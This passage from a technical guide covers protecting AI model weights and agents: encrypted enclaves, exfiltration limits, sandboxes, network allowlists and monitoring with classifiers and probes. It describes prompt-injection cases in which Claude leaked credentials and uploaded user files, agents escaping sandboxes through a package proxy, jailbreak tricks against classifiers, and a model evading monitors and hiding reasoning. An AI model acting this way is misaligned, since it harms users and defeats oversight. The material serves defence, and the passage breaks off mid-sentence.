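Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic published their design a year before NVIDIA's general release. It has the same outline of encrypted weights, attestation and key release, but it explains in more detail where to store the key and how parties who distrust each other can agree on what the protected code does.

The most convenient place to keep the key is the cloud company's key-management service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this partly defeats the purpose. An attacker who takes over the insurer's cloud administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights, and so could the cloud company. Running a key service on the insurer's own machine avoids both problems, but the insurer then has to secure that machine and verify attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. The third option is to generate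 the key inside the enclave and never let it out. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this, although some enclaves have no persistent storage for a key. An insurer should probably run the key service on its own premises.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging each use of the decryption key, wherever it is stored. For particularly dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

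A matching measurement is reassuring only if the measured software is trustworthy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the program in the enclave to be a generic model loader that contains no secrets, with source code that all the parties can audit. To check that the running program came from that source, the parties need a reproducible build, which lets each of them compile the code and get exactly the same file as the published one. If the model's owner alone controls the build, the insurer can't rule out an added function that leaks its claims.

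The design also lets a customer check the machine. The insurer's application can request the enclave's attestation report, verify it, and encrypt the claim with a public key from the report, so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Without this step, the cloud company might decrypt the claim when it enters the company's network, before passing it to the enclave, which would leave the customer's data less protected than the weights. Commercial services now offer something similar. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one in which neither the infrastructure provider, the serving software, the model provider nor Cohere should have access to plaintext prompts during inference.

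### How much speed it costs

Measured performance losses from this protection range from almost nothing to more than a third of a server's output. Yin and Wang (2026) report in *The Serialized Bridge* that studies of the H100 generation in 2024 and 2025 found that the GPU itself computes within a few per cent of its normal speed. They measured matrix multiplication on a newer B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. Losses were larger when serving a model to users, both in their tests on the B300 and in tests at Mozilla by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), reported in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

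| Test | GPUs | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light online traffic | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, text generation | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, text generation | 27.6% |
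| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, ten prompt and answer lengths | 1.2% (median) |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training two models of about 40 billion parameters | 10–13% |

All these losses are relative to the normal run. Wang and colleagues give 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide by the slower, confidential result. Users would also wait longer for the first token, by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low numbers, but they also published the worst result in the table.

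The loss on a single GPU comes from the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for each command sent to the GPU. One vLLM set-up sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which adds more than two milliseconds per step. Yin and Wang ruled out command delays on their machine and attribute the loss to small data copies instead. Inference software normally copies one step's results back while the GPU starts on the next, but in confidential mode the copies queue up and the program waits. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on Qwen3.6-27B by switching off vLLM's overlapping scheduler with one command-line option. Each explanation may be right for a particular combination of hardware and software, and both suggest that the CPU and GPU should exchange data in fewer, larger batches.

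Encrypting the links between GPUs adds further overhead that software can't remove. Asad and Grunseid reduced it by running the MiniMax model on four GPUs instead of eight, which kept 94% of the throughput.

Start-up can also be slow, which matters when an operator needs to add servers quickly, as an insurer might on the morning after a storm. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential B300 with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote for the purpose.

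Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity on a single H100 as a first guess, then testing with real traffic. This is reasonable for an organisation that runs standard software, but one with engineers to tune it can probably reserve less extra capacity. None of the three tests checked whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs with Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, turned off.

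### Attacks by somebody who can touch the machine

The cloud company physically holds the server. In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that involve opening a server and inserting a device between the processor and its memory chips. The memory is encrypted, but in the designs they attacked, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By observing or replaying ciphertexts, the researchers extracted secrets from confidential machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. A thief with such a key could forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the insurer's broker might send that machine the weights.

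Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA takes the same position on most physical attacks and tells customers to keep the hosts in physically secure data centres. This position is fair if the insurer is worried about another tenant or a remote administrator, but much weaker if the insurer distrusts the cloud company, which owns the data centre. This position also falls short of RAND's two highest levels, which call for protection against physical attack.

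Attestation also has a gap in some multi-GPU machines. On the B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, software on the host divides the GPUs among customers and programs the switches that connect them. A customer can verify the CPU and each GPU, but not the host software or the routes it sets. The customer still has to trust the host to divide and connect the GPUs correctly, and Yin and Wang argue that providers should disclose this.

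### What NVIDIA's design leaves out

NVIDIA also says that its design doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the application. If vLLM has a bug, it still has that bug in the enclave, and an attacker who exploits it gets into the protected memory, which holds the decrypted weights. The hidden text in the contractor's PDF works just as well in an enclave as outside one.

The design doesn't guarantee availability either, since the cloud company can shut down a workload at any time or refuse to start it. The design also doesn't secure the network between applications, so the insurer still needs mutual TLS between its gateway and the inference server. Storage outside the enclave needs its own protection, and NVIDIA warns that the host can tamper with the disks it attaches to a workload. Ordinary environment variables are also untrusted because they come from the cluster's management software, which the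 host's owner may control.

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a research system, to fill one of these gaps for agents. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, uses hardware privilege levels to separate them, and checks each tool call against a policy that the agent can't alter. It doesn't defend against physical attacks, denial of service, or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing.

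### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

An attacker who gets inside the enclave is past the broker's checks and can read the weights, but still has to get them out of the building. In February 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out that weights are much larger than most secrets. A defender could therefore limit the total data leaving the inference servers so tightly that even an attacker with full control of those servers couldn't remove the model.

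The time needed to copy a model off a server is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits. At 10 Gbit/s, copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, which is too short for anyone to respond. If the connection is capped at 10 Mbit/s, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. The cap has to be on equipment that the attacker doesn't control, such as a network switch outside the server.

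Anthropic had bandwidth controls in place by May 2025. According to its report *Activating ASL3 protections*, these controls can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, and the company expected its limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the model's weights before detection. Anthropic uses the controls alongside other measures, including two-party authorization.

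Customers' answers have to leave by the same route as any stolen weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. Sending that much text takes 93 Mbit/s on average, so a cap of 10 Mbit/s would block nearly nine-tenths of it. A cap just high enough for the customers would let an attacker who used the full capacity take the model in a day. The estimate is very uncertain. One reader replied to the post with a range of 1 to 10 TB for both the weights and a data centre's daily output, which means the theft could take anywhere from a few hours to ten days.

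Compressing the answers before they leave allows a tighter cap. Language models are good at predicting text, and predictable text needs few bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper behind that post, reduced real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size with a general model and 9% with versions adapted to particular topics. This would stretch one day to between five and ten days. But thieves can also compress what they steal. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model 16-fold with little loss of accuracy.

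An attacker who controls the inference server can hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers by steering the choice of words, then collect the answers through customer accounts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a defence against this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the server picks one using numbers generated from a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model and seed can therefore work out which token an uncompromised server would have picked. It can check a whole answer in parallel, which is faster than generating one.

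The two servers don't always agree, because tiny rounding differences sometimes change the choice between two close candidates. An attacker can still hide information in those choices, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues cut the usable capacity to less than 0.5% of the traffic. That would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days, by which time the model might be out of date.

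*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that an operator can run after every response, for as long as the server is in use, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The test quickly caught attackers who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew it and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 responses. Stealing a whole model at that rate might take too long, but an attacker could still steal a password or a private key.

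The insurer's secret is also small. Its fine-tuning may be just an adapter, a separate file of around 100 MB that adjusts the public base model. Copying that file out through a 10 Mbit/s cap would take 80 seconds. A speed cap mainly helps a laboratory with a huge secret model, and the insurer would gain more from restricting which addresses its servers can connect to.

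## Containing the workload with sandboxes and network limits

Limits on where a server can connect help guard against unexpected behaviour by the model as well as theft. Engineers who favour containment argue that nobody can fully predict what a model will do or what code it will write, so the surest safeguard is to limit what that code can reach.

### Why limit reach

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage, which Anthropic calls the blast radius, grows with every system the agent can use. Limiting what the agent can reach caps the damage, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model's own mistake.

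The alternatives to containment, such as human approval and classifiers, depend on catching a problem in time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required permission to change files, run commands or use the network, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. A classifier that now handles many approvals misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task.

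In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences rely on detecting departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. The employee would also have passed an identity check. A network rule blocking the upload would have stopped the theft regardless of anyone's intentions.

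### Five kinds of isolation

A program gets access to files, memory and the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the kernel and the machine sandboxed code shares with everything else.

| Kind of isolation | What the code shares with the host | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, the hardware and any files the rules allow | Many short commands on a developer's own computer |
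| Container | The kernel and the hardware | An organisation's own reviewed software |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The hardware and a restricted part of the kernel | Model-written code on ordinary rented machines |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware and the software that manages virtual machines | Strangers' code on a shared server |
| Separate hardware | Only the connections somebody installs | Tests of models with dangerous abilities |

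Process restrictions are rules that the host's kernel applies to one program, such as allowing it to write to only one folder and blocking all network connections. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, found that their own tool added about 5 milliseconds to start-up time and did not clearly slow a database. On the same workstation, a Docker container took about 44 times as long to run a trivial command, and the database inside it reached 76% of its normal throughput. Their tool doesn't defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend small virtual machines when hostile customers share a server.

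A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but every container on the machine uses the same kernel. A single kernel flaw can therefore compromise all the customers on a server, as *Aquifer* (2026) points out. The table's ranking is rough at this end, because a container with an open network, like the insurer's, may be more dangerous than an ordinary process under strict rules.

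gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and has very restricted access to the host's kernel. The gVisor documentation compares this to a virtual machine, since there are two kernels. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, still count it as sharing the host's kernel, although they work for Edera, which makes a competing product.

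The extra layer slows some kinds of work more than others. According to gVisor (2021), intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, while a native Linux call took about 70. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a healthcare deployment, reports an added 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and a 20 to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the added delay. A program that makes many system calls would slow down more, and some software doesn't run on gVisor at all. Anthropic uses gVisor containers for the code that Claude runs in its chat product.

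A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker microVMs also have few simulated devices, which leaves less to attack. Cloud platforms now commonly give each agent a separate microVM, according to *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026).

Start-up figures for virtual machines vary widely. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker but didn't measure it. Moore and Zenla's own system, which also gives each container its own kernel, took about 1.1 seconds to start, compared with 381 milliseconds for Docker. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that Firecracker was not the fastest to boot, contrary to an earlier paper. Operators can avoid much of the wait by saving a snapshot of a machine that has already started and loading copies of it. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that keeps many small snapshots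 with different software packages loaded and picks the smallest one that covers most of what a script needs.

An agent's microVM also ties up memory. It is nearly idle while it waits for the model, but the host still holds as much memory for it as it used at its peak. Wu and colleagues had the agent's software report to the host which memory it no longer needed. In tests with three coding agents, this cut memory use by 34 to 45% and increased the agents' running time by 1 to 5%.

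MicroVMs also need processor features that many rented machines don't offer. Moore and Zenla put the price of Amazon's cheapest whole server at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest ordinary machine. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a whole server can run many microVMs, but a small organisation may not have enough work to fill a server.

Code on separate hardware shares no processor or memory with anything else, but it needs a whole machine. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a proposed design that would keep powerful models off outside networks and enforce the limits in hardware, with fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. A laboratory might want this for a model skilled at hacking. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many attackable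 features to contain such a model.

The insurer's agent runs only one or two short scripts per claim, so an extra second hardly matters. It should probably use a microVM if its cloud machines support one, and gVisor if they don't.

### Limiting the network

Even the strongest of these sandboxes won't protect the claims data if the code inside can send it anywhere. The usual starting point is default denial, which blocks every unapproved connection. For example, GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* states that its agents can reach only the customer's GitLab server unless an administrator allows other connections.

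Administrators then add an allowlist, a list of approved destinations, and a proxy outside the sandbox to enforce it. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that does this for agents in Firecracker microVMs. If the insurer used it, a script's request for an outside service would go through these steps:

1. The microVM has no network card, so the request can leave only through a dedicated channel to a proxy on the host.
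2. The proxy compares the destination with the allowlist. If it isn't listed, the request waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.
3. The proxy looks up the destination's numerical address itself, because an agent that can make its own look-ups can use them to send data out.
4. It refuses private network addresses and the cloud's metadata service, even if somebody has put them on the allowlist. This prevents the script from collecting the rented machine's own credentials.
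5. If the service requires a key, the script has only a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real key, and does so only for the service that the key belongs to.

A separate program that the agent can't reach must also approve each connection, and it signs a record of the decision. All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on a real machine. But the system is a first version with about 25,600 lines of new code, and it doesn't yet use Firecracker's extra layer of confinement on the host. Anthropic advises caution with custom components because the established sandboxing tools in its products held up while its own proxy failed.

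### Indirect paths to the internet

Suppose the insurer's developers want the agent's scripts to install Python libraries. They keep the internet blocked and allow one internal service, a package proxy that downloads libraries from public sites and keeps copies for the whole company. The connections now look like this:

```
agent's sandbox ──X── internet                      (blocked)
agent's sandbox ────> package proxy ────> internet  (both allowed)
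```

The sandbox has no direct internet access, but the agent, or an attacker steering it, can still reach the internet by taking control of the package proxy and using its connection. Abeles concludes in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* that if a workload can take over a service on its allowlist, it can reach everything that service can. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes how agents at OpenAI got out through a package proxy, their only permitted connection, and also used it as a message board.

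The package proxy is already inside the private network, so the network alone doesn't solve this problem. Abeles recommends restricting the proxy. A script only needs to download packages, so the proxy should refuse its requests to administrative functions. The proxy should be able to reach only the package sites it serves, and someone should investigate unusual traffic, such as long connections or large outgoing transfers. More generally, Abeles would protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet. For the insurer, that would include the inference server.

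A mirror that a separate machine fills in advance with reviewed packages is safer still, because it needs no internet connection while the agent uses it. For a script that adds up invoices, the insurer could install the necessary libraries beforehand and give the sandbox no network at all.

An approved service can also leak data while working as intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included them. In a case reported to the company, a malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the proxy permitted because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the service offers, and its proxy for this traffic now accepts only requests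 that carry the session's own token.

Ghosh acknowledges a similar gap in Tracekit Box, which controls which services an agent may contact but not what the agent sends them. An approved service that fetches content for its callers can therefore pass the agent's data on. Wang and Zheng's tool allows more precise limits, restricting a program to particular HTTP methods and paths, such as downloads from one folder. For encrypted traffic, however, the sandbox must trust a certificate that lets the proxy read the contents.

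### A checklist for an engineered sandbox

An ad hoc sandbox may use the same microVM as an engineered one, so the choice of technology doesn't settle which kind an organisation has. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives a long list of requirements in CoSAI (2026). Six of them, or close relatives, make a reasonable minimum:

1. Independent enforcement. The limits come from the operating system, the virtual machine or a proxy, and the code inside can't change them. OpenAI warns that an agent's harness doesn't necessarily isolate anything. A sentence in the prompt telling the agent to stay offline doesn't count either.
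2. No shared secrets. The sandbox contains no reusable passwords, cloud credentials or access to the host's container controls. Ghosh's system also leaves out credential files when it copies a project into the microVM.
3. A stated list of reachable services. For each one, the list gives the functions the agent can use and the places the service itself can connect to. It includes the model's own API, which is easy to forget and which CoSAI treats as a possible way out for data.
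4. Tests that the boundary holds. Before each run, a program tries forbidden connections and files and confirms that they fail. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* shows why this is necessary: one Linux setting that claimed to cut off the network let everything through, with no error.
5. Alerts. Blocked connections, attempts to reach the metadata service and changes to the sandbox's settings all notify somebody. The records are stored where the agent can't edit them.
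6. A working stop control. An operator can shut down the sandbox and close its connections from outside, without the agent's cooperation, and has practised doing so. Ghosh's system also stops the sandbox if it can't save a record it is required to keep.

The insurer could meet most of these with existing tools. The third is probably the hardest to maintain, because the list becomes wrong as soon as somebody adds a feature to a listed service.

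### How sandboxes fit into zero trust

Sandboxes are a component of zero trust, even though they have a boundary like the network perimeter that zero trust was supposed to replace. The old perimeter gave access to whatever was inside it. A good sandbox is designed on the assumption that the code inside is hostile, so it checks what that code tries to send out. In NIST's terms, each exit from the sandbox is a policy enforcement point.

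Sandboxes and network limits also need the other components. CoSAI describes an agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class, using its legitimate access to the booking system. No sandbox would have prevented this, because the booking system never checked whose reservation the agent could cancel. Conversely, OpenAI points out that permission to analyse customer records is incomplete unless something also limits where the data can go. For example, a scoped token can restrict the insurer's agent to claim 4417, but a network limit is needed to stop the agent from sending that claim to a stranger.

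InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) recommends keeping sandboxes as one part of a wider zero-trust architecture. An agent that escapes its sandbox then still has to get past the next check. In *Sandboxing and AI*, akingscote (2026) similarly prefers nested defences to a single sandbox, and lists seven layers that include isolation, data protection, control over actions and monitoring.

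### Agents that need files, tools and networks

One objection to strict isolation is that an agent without files, tools or a network is safe but not very useful. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its chat product, where the sandbox starts empty each session and Claude can't access the user's own files. Many people seem to choose usefulness over safety. *SideKernel* (2026) says, based on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox.

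A firm boundary can give an agent more freedom inside it. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that blocked the network by default and allowed changes only in the project folder, requests for permission fell by 84%. Access can also be partial. Claude Cowork can access only the folders a user selects, and can have permission to read files, to edit them, or to edit but not delete them. Ghosh's system returns an agent's work as a list of proposed changes and checks each file before changing the original.

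A task can also be split so that no part has every dangerous ability. Wang and Zheng explain that the worst combination is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. At the insurer, one model session could read the contractor's PDF without access to the network or other claims, and pass on only the amounts. A second session with wider access would add them to the claim without opening the PDF. Hidden instructions would reach only the session without network access. That session could still pass on a false amount, and Wang and Zheng concede that their tool limits what each stage can do but not what it passes to the next.

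This works well for routine claims. It is harder for a fraud investigator's agent, which may need to search the open web and read private files in an order nobody can plan. The insurer could split that work too, but the agent would be less useful.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic's business customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The virtual machine that isolates Claude also keeps that software out. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

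## Monitoring inference traffic and model behaviour

Credentials, protected hardware and sandboxes don't reveal whether an insurer's AI agent is using its permissions to summarise a claim for a flooded kitchen or to follow instructions hidden in a contractor's PDF. Security teams that put monitoring first agree that an organisation needs these controls too.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes the problem of the hijacked authorized agent. Such an agent passes every access check because it uses a legitimate user's credentials for things that user is allowed to do. It can also send stolen data out in prompts to its language model, over an encrypted connection that the firewall has to allow. Detecting the hijack requires comparing what the agent does with what it was supposed to do.

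### Where to look

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include regular audits of how people and programs use a model, and automatic detection of unusual incoming and outgoing traffic. Operators can collect evidence for both at four main points in a serving system.

| Place | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Caller, time, number of requests, prompts, answers | A stolen key, requests for harmful help, systematic copying of the model |
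| Inference server | Response times, errors, token counts | Attempts to use up computing power, a route around the gateway |
| Agent runtime | Tool calls and their results, the model's written reasoning | Prompt injection, an agent going beyond its task |
| Host | Files opened, programs started, connections, bytes sent | Theft of credentials or weights, a script that does more than the agent reported |

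The records are most useful when compared with each other. If the inference server handled 10,200 requests in an hour and the gateway forwarded only 10,000, somebody has probably found a way around the gateway. The agent runtime may record only that the agent ran a script to add up invoices, while the host's records show that the script also opened a credentials file.

Some attacks leave no trace in any of these places. For example, hidden text could inflate the repair bill while the caller, token count, tool calls and files all look normal. To catch this, the insurer would need a separate program to add up the invoice and compare the totals. The insurer would also need to protect the logs, since they contain customers' claims.

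### Catching someone who is copying the model

An attacker can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by sending it thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. A cap on upload speed doesn't prevent this, because the answers are ordinary traffic to a paying customer.

Each question also looks ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, studied attacks that used medical questions, reading-comprehension exercises and sentences based on Wikipedia. One existing text-anomaly detector did no better than chance when it judged these queries one at a time. Liu and colleagues instead compare a whole batch of queries with normal traffic:

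1. A small language model converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The detector takes 1,500 new queries and 1,500 normal ones from the past, and calculates a score called the maximum mean discrepancy:

```
score = average similarity among the new queries
      + average similarity among the normal queries
      - 2 × average similarity between the two groups
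```

3. If both groups come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. A batch with an unusual mix of topics scores higher.
4. The detector repeats this with 20 normal batches and averages the scores. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than 95% of the scores from comparing normal batches with each other.

Liu and colleagues tested a method that checks batches of queries for attacks. An operator can set it up without any examples of attacks. In tests on 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, it raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches and flagged every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It flagged 93.7% of batches in which one query in ten was the attacker's, but only 59% when it was one in twenty.

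The method needs a lot of traffic. With batches of 100 queries, it caught fewer than 5% of the attacks at either of those mixtures. An attacker can also choose queries that look more normal. In one test, this cut detection at the one-in-twenty level from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the stolen copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

A slow attacker could be harder to deal with, because the attacker's queries may end up in the sample of "normal" traffic used to calibrate the detector. When 5% of that sample came from an attacker, one detector raised false alarms on 63% of clean batches. Legitimate changes in traffic could also cause false alarms. The morning after a storm, nearly all of an insurer's queries would be about water damage, and a detector calibrated on last month's claims might well raise an alarm.

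### Ten million requests and a hundred harmful ones

Suppose a large provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes more than 100 analysts, each of whom finds about one harmful request a day.

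A higher detection rate would barely raise the share of alerts that are true, since catching all 100 harmful requests would add only one true alert. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.001%.

A more practical solution is staged review, in which a slower, more accurate classifier examines only the 10,099 alerts from the first one. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, the analysts receive 94 true alerts and 100 false ones, about a day's work for two people. The provider misses five more harmful requests, but the slower classifier runs on just 0.1% of the traffic.

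Using a second classifier to check the first one's alerts only works if the second can detect the first one's mistakes. If both misclassify the same requests, the second will confirm many of the false alerts.

Judging requests in groups also reduces the number of false alarms. A service that receives 10 million requests a day would make about 6,700 decisions if it judged them in batches of 1,500. At the 0.3% false-alarm rate that Liu and colleagues measured, about 20 of those decisions would be false alarms, although an analyst would have to search 1,500 requests for the cause of each one.

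### How well current classifiers perform

Anthropic uses staged review to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this system used about 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Attackers also found ways around it, such as telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt.

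Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. To save money, they later put a linear probe in front of it. The probe scores each token using a learned weighted sum of the model's internal activations, then averages the scores over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't cause an alert. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

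The table compares four designs. A serious jailbreak is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
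| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The first row is a later version of the original design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38%. The compute figures are relative to that row. If that version added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, as the original did, the last design would add less than 1%.

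The combination worked partly because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. In a trial on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

At that rate, the provider with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. If only 100 were harmful, at least 4,900 refusals would be mistakes. That many mistakes may be acceptable for refusals, because users can rephrase their questions, but a refusal would be a poor reason to close somebody's account.

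The jailbreak figures also depend on who is attacking. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one serious jailbreak, but it didn't work on all eight questions. They found no universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Google DeepMind's results for hacking requests are weaker, probably because requests to attack a system look much like requests to defend one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

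| Type of traffic | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that another model had rewritten as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

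Neither comes close to the 99% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate in the example above, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the probe's doubtful cases to Flash, the combination had a lower average error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. These comparisons have large uncertainties, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

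An earlier type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones because it averaged a brief harmful passage with everything around it. The newer probe looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text instead. The insurer runs an open-weight model and can read the activations, so it could train its own probe, but it should test the probe on claims files of realistic length.

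### Monitoring a whole task

Classifiers that check one exchange or one action at a time can miss a problem that develops over hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose steps could each look acceptable while the sequence got around a security control. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. The user then examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity.

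OpenAI also monitors its research systems in several stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple classifiers check the model's activations at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full history, and the most serious alerts go to staff. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, a far larger share than Anthropic's classifiers use. OpenAI expanded the system after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Before then, it had not monitored every run that used tools.

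Enough filtering can reduce alerts to a number that people can handle. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many came from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many cases both missed.

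A capable model might also learn to hide things from a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. These tests were artificial, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. The results are still a good reason to keep records from the host as well, because the operating system records that a program opened a stolen file even if the model leaves the file out of its reasoning.

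### AEGIS and declared limits

Li and colleagues built AEGIS around records of this kind for shared scientific computing clusters, where an agent usually has all of its user's permissions. AEGIS checks an action against limits declared in advance instead of estimating whether it looks suspicious.

The limits cover data, network connections, tools, running time and memory, and the flow of data between projects or agents. For claim 4417, they might let the agent read that claim's folder, contact only the model and the claims database, send out at most 200 KB, and run only Python. They might also require the agent to finish within ten minutes and prevent it from sharing files with other agents.

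AEGIS enforces the limits as follows:

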